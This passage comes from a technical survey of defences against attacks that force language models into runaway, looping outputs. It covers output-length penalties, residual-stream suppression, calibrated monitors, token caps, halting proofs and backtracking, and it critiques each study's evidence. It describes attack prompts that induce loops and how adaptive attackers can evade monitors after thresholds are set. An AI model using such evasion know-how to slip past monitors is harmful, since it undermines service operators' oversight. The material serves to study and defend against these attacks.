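where $n$ is the current length, $d$ is the average gap so far between the largest logit and the end token's, and $c$ counts the most frequent token since the soft limit. The constants $\eta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength. Suppose the gap is 16, $\eta$ is 1/8, the output is 100 tokens past its limit, the end token's logit is 4 and repetition adds 10. The new logit is 1.84 × 14 = 25.8. If the largest logit is 20, the end token becomes the most likely one.

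In tests with a soft limit of 1,000 tokens, the method ended outputs near the limit. But the formula multiplies the end token's logit, so its effect depends on whether that logit is positive or negative. With the same factor of 1.84 and no repetition, a logit of −5 would become −9.2, making the end token less likely.

PD3F does not shorten a new user's first attack, because a new user's soft limit equals the token cap. It can also penalise an innocent user whose request included a document written by an attacker.

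Zhang and colleagues report that in most of their attack scenarios, harmless requests went through more than four times as fast as with first-come, first-served processing. Both queueing by reputation and shorter outputs contributed to the speedup. On Llama-3.1-8B under the fluent attack, switching off the end-token adjustment increased the total processing time from 5,468 to 12,776 seconds.

Without an attack, the effect on speed was mixed. The table gives completed requests per minute.

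| Model | First come, first served | PD3F | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.27 | 8.54 | +17% |
| Llama 70B | 0.63 | 0.38 | −40% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.80 | 6.45 | −5% |
| Qwen 7B | 5.64 | 6.22 | +10% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.45 | 4.16 | +21% |
| Qwen 72B | 0.79 | 0.98 | +24% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the methods as comparable, but Llama 70B took about 7,900 seconds instead of 4,750 to finish the same work. Each figure covers only 50 requests, so a few long outputs could account for some of the differences.

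The evidence on answer quality is also inconclusive. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell by 4 to 5 percentage points on all three models tested. On two other benchmarks, some scores rose and others fell, with Llama 8B gaining 18 points on grade-school mathematics. With 100 questions per benchmark, the test is too small to show whether the drops on MMLU reflect chance or a real loss.

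### Suppressing repetition inside the model

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, try to prevent induced loops by changing the model's activations. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. In a loop, what a layer adds at one token should be similar to what it added one cycle earlier. Their method, Tokenwise Residual Comparison (TRC), measures the average difference

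$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q} |r_{t+q} - r_t|$$

where $r_t$ is the layer's contribution at token $t$, $q$ is the length of the cycle and $Q$ is the set of positions compared. TRC uses these differences on attacked and harmless outputs to choose one layer. It then reduces 5% of the coordinates of the stream entering that layer by about 73%. The choice is fixed after calibration, and the model runs with the change on every later request.

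The table shows the share of attack outputs that looped without and with TRC, on three models that accept images. TRC was calibrated only on separate examples of the image attack.

| Model | Image attack | First text attack | Second text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92% → 16% | 96% → 56% | 100% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 60% | 32% → 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88% → 8% | 76% → 0% | Not tested |

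The average loop rate fell from 85.5% to 28.5%. On InstructBLIP and Qwen, TRC worked much better against the attack used for calibration than against the other two. All the attack examples had cycles of one or two tokens, so the results may not extend to loops of whole sentences or paragraphs.

The defence had little measured effect on harmless requests. Average accuracy on two sets of questions about images fell from 80.5% to 80.0%. For five text-only models, MMLU accuracy changed by −2 to +1 points. But these tasks provide little evidence about how the defence affects legitimate repetition. In one of the accuracy tests, the average answer was about two tokens long, too short to contain a list or a repeated sentence.

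Zhang, Zhou and colleagues included only five controls with legitimate repetition, all on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each prompt asked for a one-sentence description of an image followed by exactly ten copies of one word. In these controls, the differences between tokens were most stable in the middle layers, as in ordinary outputs, while in the attacks they were most stable in the first few layers. The researchers conclude that TRC does not simply detect repeated words.

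That conclusion is stronger than the controls support. TRC looks for a cycle only if one repeated pattern covers more than half the output, and in the paper's two printed examples the ten copies make up only about a third. If the controls went through the same procedure, TRC compared neighbouring tokens across the whole output, most of which was ordinary description. The paper also does not report whether the model still wrote all ten copies with the suppression on. TRC raises no alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with a monitor's.

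### Calibration against someone who adapts

A conformal threshold relies on exchangeability, which an attacker breaks by choosing prompts after the builder has set the threshold, and perhaps in response to it. The false-alarm limit still holds for ordinary users whose outputs the attack does not affect. But even calibrating the monitor on many earlier attacks does not limit how many new attacks it misses.

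Suppose a monitor detects 99% of the attack prompts in its builder's collection. If an attacker tries 500 new prompts, each with an independent 1% chance of evading detection, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the attacker then reuses that prompt, the 99% detection rate no longer describes the attacks the service receives. This limitation also applies to sequential tests.

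Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) gives a further reason to doubt very high detection rates. It concerns attackers who slightly alter an input to a classifier, such as an image classifier, to change the predicted class. Suppose a detector accepts every clean input and the classifier labels each one correctly. Suppose also that when an input is altered by any distance up to $\varepsilon$, either the detector rejects it or the classifier still labels it correctly.

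This detector can be turned into a classifier that resists alterations up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered input, the classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search must succeed, because the clean original lies within that distance. The input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so its label is correct. The classifier fails on no larger a share of inputs than the detector does.

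The search may take far too long to run, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr instead used it to check published claims about detectors. If the reported detection rates were correct, most of the detectors he examined could be turned into classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built, which suggests that the rates were too optimistic.

The argument carries over to text only partly. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, a limit on how far the attacker can move, and a correct label that the alteration does not change. The number of token edits satisfies the triangle inequality, and adding a string to a harmful request usually leaves it harmful. A detector that handled every change of up to 20 tokens would therefore imply that there is a classifier of harmful requests that resists changes of up to 10 tokens. But many jailbreaks add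 hundreds of tokens, and a limit that large would also allow edits that change a prompt's meaning entirely.

For runaway outputs, the argument applies even less. Whether an output runs on depends on the model and on random draws, so the prompt has no fixed label. A monitor that reads the output can also count its tokens. Tramèr's result is a reason to be sceptical of prompt monitors tested only on known attacks, but it does not show that runaway outputs are hard to detect.

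### A credible test

A test has to include attackers who know the monitor's signal and threshold and try to evade the monitor. None of the three defences above faced such attackers. Rubenbauer and colleagues state that they assume attackers will not adapt to their monitor, and the tests of PD3F and TRC used existing kinds of attack. The report of a test with adaptive attackers should state how much time and how many attempts the authorised testers were allowed, and give the result of their best attack as well as the average. If the builder then changes the monitor, the testers have to start again.

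The builder should set the false-alarm rate before the test, using harmless outputs that the testers do not use. A limit of 5% would allow a direct comparison with the loop monitors of De Negri and colleagues. SENTRY's detection rates would probably be lower at that limit, because its threshold would have to rise from the 75th percentile of harmless scores to about the 95th.

The harmless outputs should include responses to tasks that resemble attacks, such as long lists, copied passages, code built from a template and requests for the same sentence many times. They should also include responses to harmless requests in unusual formats. The test needs enough outputs of each kind to measure a separate false-alarm rate for each. Even if a monitor raised no alarm on five harmless repetitive outputs, its true false-alarm rate on such tasks could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence. Showing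 that the rate is at most 5% would take 59 such outputs without an alarm.

Tests of a monitor should also report how much damage each attack did before the monitor stopped it. In their survey, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found no standard way to compare studies, and they recommend measuring the output, the load on the hardware and the effect on the service together. For agents, the test should count tokens across all model calls and tools, because an attack can spread the extra tokens over many steps and still leave a normal final answer.

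## Guaranteeing that generation stops

An alarm saves tokens only on the outputs that trigger it. Other runaway outputs continue until something else ends them, so a monitor needs a separate limit that stops generation even when no alarm goes off.

### What a token cap guarantees

With a token cap of 4,096, no output exceeds 4,096 tokens, whatever the model, the prompt or the attacker. The monitor lowers the average length by stopping loops early. Suppose loops start at token 1,000 and the monitor stops 90% of them 500 tokens later. Looping outputs then average 0.9 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 4,096 ≈ 1,760 tokens. If an attacker finds a prompt that causes loops the monitor misses, every output from that prompt uses the full 4,096.

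A cap only counts tokens, so it cuts off a long proof and a loop alike, and only once the output has reached the limit. Lowering the cap saves tokens on runaway outputs but cuts off more healthy ones. A builder can control the rate of healthy outputs cut off with the conformal rule used for alarm thresholds. Setting the cap at the length of the 95th shortest of 99 healthy outputs cuts off at most 5% of similar outputs on average. The builder has to collect those 99 outputs under a much higher cap, or the sample will be missing the longest ones.

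A cap on each output does not limit the total tokens used in a task. An agent that calls the model 50 times can use 204,800 tokens without any call exceeding 4,096, so agents also need a token budget for the whole task.

### When a greedy loop never ends

In principle, a builder could also prove that a particular loop will never end. Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *Non-Halting Queries*, give an exact condition for this under greedy decoding. They assume that the model reads only the most recent $w$ tokens, so older tokens drop out of view as the text grows. Suppose the output begins with $b$ tokens of other text and then repeats a cycle of $c$ tokens. The cycle continues forever if and only if it persists up to token

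$$\ell^* = b + c + w$$

A cycle that continues forever obviously reaches this token. To prove the other direction, consider the window after $b + w$ tokens, when it contains only tokens from the cycle. After another $c$ tokens, the window has moved forward by exactly one cycle, so it contains the same tokens in the same order:

$$(x_{b+1}, \dots, x_{b+w}) = (x_{b+c+1}, \dots, x_{b+c+w})$$

The decoder is deterministic, so it chooses the same next token in both cases. That token continues the cycle, so the next two windows also match, and the cycle repeats forever. The end token never appears because it is not part of the cycle.

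For example, a decoder with a window of 4 tokens might output 3 initial tokens followed by A, B, A, B and so on. Before token 8, the window contains A, B, A, B, and the decoder chooses A. The window is the same before token 10, so the decoder has to choose A again. Once the cycle has lasted to token 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, it can never stop.

A shorter run of repetition does not prove that the output will repeat forever, because the window still contains the prompt or the text before the loop. For example, if a user asks for the same sentence ten times, the output repeats exactly through the tenth copy and then stops.

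For a modern model, the proof comes too late to be useful. With a window of 128,000 tokens, 600 initial tokens and a 40-token cycle, the loop has to continue until token 128,640 before the proof applies. At 50 tokens per second that takes 43 minutes, while a cap of 4,096 tokens ends the output after 82 seconds.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a service that stops when the prompt and output together fill the context window. The window never slides, so no output can reach the required length. Even with a sliding window, the next token may depend on more than the last $w$ tokens, because decoders usually cache intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some of those results depend on text that has since left the window.

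### How long loops survive under sampling

Hammouri and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds when top-p sampling leaves only the repeated token at every step of the cycle. Otherwise, each draw might break the loop. If each token has probability $q$ of staying in the loop, the loop lasts at least $n$ tokens with probability $q^n$.

| Chance of staying in the loop, per token | Average length of the loop in tokens | Chance of lasting 4,000 tokens | Chance of lasting 128,000 tokens |
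|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.8% | Practically zero |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 67% | 0.0003% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 96% | 28% |

Under this assumption, every sampled loop breaks eventually, but if the repeated token has a probability of 0.9999 at each step, about two thirds of loops last at least 4,000 tokens. If that is its probability at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative token, the share rises to 99% at a temperature of 0.7 and falls to 3.5% at 1.3.

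Breaking the loop does not end the output, since the model may return to the same text or idea. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how many failed answers to the 2025 AIME problems went back to a line of reasoning that had already proved wrong. The share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 52% and 38% for the 7B model. Pipis and colleagues describe a higher temperature as a stopgap because it does not correct the learning errors that cause the loops.

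### A minimum probability for the end token

A decoder can also make outputs end by keeping the end token's probability at or above some minimum $\varepsilon$ at every step. Each token then continues the output with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. If $L$ is the length, including the end token,

$$\Pr(L > n) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all $n$ from zero upwards:

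$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\Pr(L>n) \le \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected length is at most 1,000 tokens, and the chance of passing 4,096 tokens is at most 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 1.7%. Both bounds hold for loops, circling and rambling because the proof does not depend on the text.

For the same reason, the minimum also ends healthy answers early. For example, it can cut off an answer that needs 2,000 tokens, even if the model on its own would give the end token almost no probability before then.

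| Minimum probability | Limit on the expected length | Highest chance of passing 4,096 tokens | Chance of cutting off the 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 66% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.7% | 86% |

No constant minimum both protects this answer and stops most runaway outputs by token 4,096. A minimum that applies only late in the output works better. For example, a minimum of 0.005 starting at token 3,000 does not affect shorter answers and lets at most 0.4% of outputs pass token 4,096. This is a soft cap, similar in purpose to the soft limit in PD3F, though PD3F does not guarantee any minimum probability.

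A late minimum can still end an answer mid-sentence. Applying it only at sentence ends would avoid that, but a loop of digits may never end a sentence.

### Guarantees from the model itself

Ordinary language models already have a minimum probability of ending the output at each step, but it is usually too small to matter. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that any transformer with a fixed number of layers ends its output with probability one when the decoder samples from the full distribution. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have a finite vocabulary, and their layers keep the activations within fixed limits however long the text becomes. The logits are therefore bounded too, so the end token's probability cannot fall below some positive constant.

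That constant can be tiny. If the end token's logit can fall 30 below the largest logit, its probability can be as low as about $10^{-13}$, which makes the bound on the expected length at least $10^{13}$ tokens.

For other kinds of network, a positive end-token probability may not be enough to guarantee that generation stops. Du and colleagues construct an example using a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and updates a memory. Its end-token probability shrinks as $1/(e^t+1)$ at step $t$, so only about 70% of its outputs ever end.

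In another of their examples, the probability shrinks more slowly, as $1/(t+1)$, and every output ends with probability one. The chance of passing $n$ tokens there is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Summing these chances over all $n$ gives an infinite expected length, even though only one output in 4,097 is longer than 4,096 tokens. A proof that outputs end with probability one therefore does not guarantee that their average length is finite.

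Truncation can remove the guarantee that outputs end. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel, can all run forever on a model that would always end under plain sampling. In the paper's construction, the end token always has some probability but is the least likely token at every step, so a decoder that drops the least likely token never selects it.

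Top-p sampling at 0.95, the earlier example, can also prevent the output from ending. If the end token has a probability of 0.001 at every step and another token has the remaining 0.999, top-p sampling keeps only the other token, so the output never ends. Plain sampling would end it after 1,000 tokens on average.

Welleck and colleagues modify top-k and top-p sampling so that the end token is always among the candidates. Rescaling then never lowers its probability, so outputs are guaranteed to end whenever the model's own minimum end-token probability is enough to ensure it. The change takes almost no work to implement, but a loop to which the model assigns high probability can still last a very long time.

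The repair was tested on two kinds of small recurrent network trained on Wikipedia text, by counting outputs that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. With plain sampling, every output ended before that limit. Greedy decoding reached it on 12.4% of prompts with one network and 1.5% with the other. Top-p sampling at 0.2 reached it on only 0.06% and 0.13%, and the repair lowered these rates to 0.04% and 0.01%. These reductions are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the proof is better evidence for the repair than the experiment is.

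The repair cannot help greedy decoding, which takes the end token only when it is the most likely one. Welleck and colleagues therefore also built a self-terminating model, whose end-token probability can only rise. At the $t$-th position it is at least

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

Once the end token's probability exceeds one half, the end token must be the most likely token, so greedy decoding stops. This takes at most about $0.69/\varepsilon$ tokens.

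They fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early transformer model, with and without this change. With greedy decoding, 37.9% of the ordinary model's outputs reached the 500-token limit, compared with none of the self-terminating model's. None could have reached it, because they used $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, which forces every greedy output to end by about token 277. The change also raised perplexity on test text from 20.9 to 27.3, a substantial loss of quality.

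Sampling from such a model ends outputs much sooner, because the rising minimum applies at every position:

$$\Pr(L>n) \le (1-\varepsilon)^{n(n+1)/2}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, at most 4% of sampled outputs would pass 50 tokens, so the method is a poor fit for long answers. A follow-up, *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022), removes the requirement that the end token's probability never falls. A text that could end after one sentence can also continue with another, so a good model may need to lower that probability again.

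### Stopping, resampling and prompting after an alarm

When an alarm fires, the decoder can end the output, start again, delete the latest tokens, or change what the model can attend to. The right choice depends on how often alarms are false and whether a partial answer is useful.

Stopping uses no further tokens, but a false alarm cuts off a healthy answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate and the loop rate measured for Apertus, about three in five stopped outputs would be healthy. Stopping is easier to justify for a background task that can be repeated than for a long program a user is waiting for.

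Resampling discards the output and generates another. If accidental loops occur on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, only 0.25% of requests fail twice. Resampling works badly against a prompt that reliably causes loops. If 90% of attempts loop, five attempts in a row will all loop 59% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the new attempt needs different settings, or it will repeat the first.

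A decoder can also keep the text and add an instruction to steer the model out of the loop. Duan and colleagues tried this on 50 numerical and 50 statement loops per model. Their standard version added the instruction after 20 repeats of a number pattern or three of a sentence. Another version added it when their early alarm for statement loops went off. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the completion rate on statement loops was 80% with the standard version and 88% with the early alarm.

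That difference is only four outputs out of 50, and a completed answer may still be wrong. The paper also describes the decoding in this experiment as both greedy and non-greedy. If it was non-greedy, sampling alone could have broken some of the loops.

### Backtracking

Ettifouri and colleagues respond to an alarm by deleting the latest tokens and generating again from an earlier point. They adjust the min-p cut-off for the new attempt, and after repeated alarms they also insert the text "Wait, let me re-check the previous step." A fixed budget limits the number of interventions.

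Backtracking has to delete enough text to remove the loop. In the earlier example with a 40-token cycle, the alarm comes 90 tokens after the onset, so deleting 50 tokens would leave the whole first cycle for the model to copy. The low-entropy alarm of De Negri and colleagues had a median delay of 536 tokens on Apertus, so the decoder would often have to delete more than 536 tokens.

Ettifouri and colleagues tested the method on their 100 grade-school mathematics problems. In the table, "fixed" counts problems that the model solved only with backtracking, and "broken" counts problems that it solved only without backtracking.

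| | Compressed to 4 bits | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without / with backtracking | 63% / 69% | 68% / 72% |
| Fixed / broken | 10 / 4 | 11 / 7 |
| p-value | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Average tokens without / with | 997 / 1,282 | 1,174 / 1,510 |
| Hit the cap without / with | 22% / 19% | 28% / 31% |

The significance test uses only the problems whose result changed. If backtracking had no effect, each of the 14 changed results for the compressed model would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would then occur 18% of the time, so the experiment does not show that backtracking improves accuracy.

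With backtracking, both versions of the model used about 28% more tokens and took about 30% longer per problem. Using the same number of tokens to generate several ordinary answers and take a majority vote might have helped as much, but Ettifouri and colleagues have not yet reported that comparison. They also have not compared backtracking with simply stopping the output.

The trial provides little evidence about backtracking in response to a well-calibrated alarm, because Ettifouri and colleagues attribute the broken answers to the first version of their monitor, which raised alarms indiscriminately. It also provides little evidence about loops, because the number of severe loops in the compressed model's outputs fell only from one to zero.

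The inserted "Wait" could make some outputs longer. Ettifouri and colleagues note that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues found that compressed reasoning models already overuse such words, and that lowering the words' probability helps. Ettifouri's team plans to test backtracking without the inserted sentence.

### Pruning the attention cache

A decoder stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which the model uses to attend to earlier text. During a loop, this cache fills with near-identical entries. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to break the loop by removing those entries.

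LoopGuard looks at the last 256 tokens and checks for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its original size.
- The most likely token has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six steps in a row.

The method acts only if at least two signs are present and a further check confirms that the text has stalled or is repeating at its end. It then keeps the cache entries for the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text, and recent tokens outside the repeated passage, up to 1,024 entries in total. The repeated text stays in the output, but the model can no longer attend to most of it.

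Xu, Wu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on LoopBench, a set of long prompts designed to cause loops (not Duan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name). Some prompts asked for facts from news articles in a strict data format, and others asked the model to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. They ran two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and a cap of 2,500 tokens. LoopGuard reduced the share of outputs that looped from 93.5–100% with the full cache to 1.3–2.7%, and the average length from roughly 2,400–2,500 tokens to 1,300–1,500.

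The measured loop rate may make LoopGuard look somewhat better than it is. An output counted as a loop only if it was at least 2,480 tokens long and crossed the same limits on distinct tokens and compression that LoopGuard uses. A rambling output that reached the cap in slightly more varied words would not count. The large drop in average length is stronger evidence, because it shows that many outputs ended before the cap.

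A comparison of simpler versions shows how much the confidence signal contributes.

| Version | Outputs that looped | Interventions per output | Interventions made too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 0 | – |
| Constant pruning | 79.8% | 12.5 | 57.6% |
| Confidence alone | 35.4% | 7.6 | 21.2% |
| Full LoopGuard | 1.3% | 4.8 | 1.7% |

The monitor based on confidence alone prevented many loops, but it intervened more often, and more often too early. This fits De Negri and colleagues' finding that healthy text contains short runs of near-certainty. Requiring a run longer than six tokens might have worked better, so the comparison does not rule out every monitor based on confidence alone.

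The timing also shows that LoopGuard responds to loops more than it prevents them. Most interventions came between tokens 800 and 1,300. Outputs typically needed three to five interventions, and the model often fell back into repetition after a single pruning.

On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 on a measure of answer overlap, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. Answers to such questions are usually only a few words long, and LoopGuard never acts during the first 64 tokens, so the test gives little information about how much false alarms harm long answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard can miss repetition that uses different words. Because LoopGuard changes the cache, only someone who runs the model can use it.

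### Budgets for repeated interventions

Resampling, prompting, backtracking and cache pruning all let generation continue, so each needs its own limit. A cap on the length of the final text does not guarantee that a backtracking decoder will stop. If the decoder generates 100 tokens, raises an alarm and deletes them, the text returns to its previous length, and the decoder could repeat this forever without reaching the cap.

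The cap should count every token the model generates, including those the decoder later deletes. Alternatively, a builder can cap the final text and limit the number of interventions. With a text cap of 4,096 tokens and at most ten interventions that delete up to 200 tokens each, the model generates no more than 6,096 tokens. Resampling attempts should share one budget, because six attempts with separate caps of 4,096 can use 24,576 tokens.
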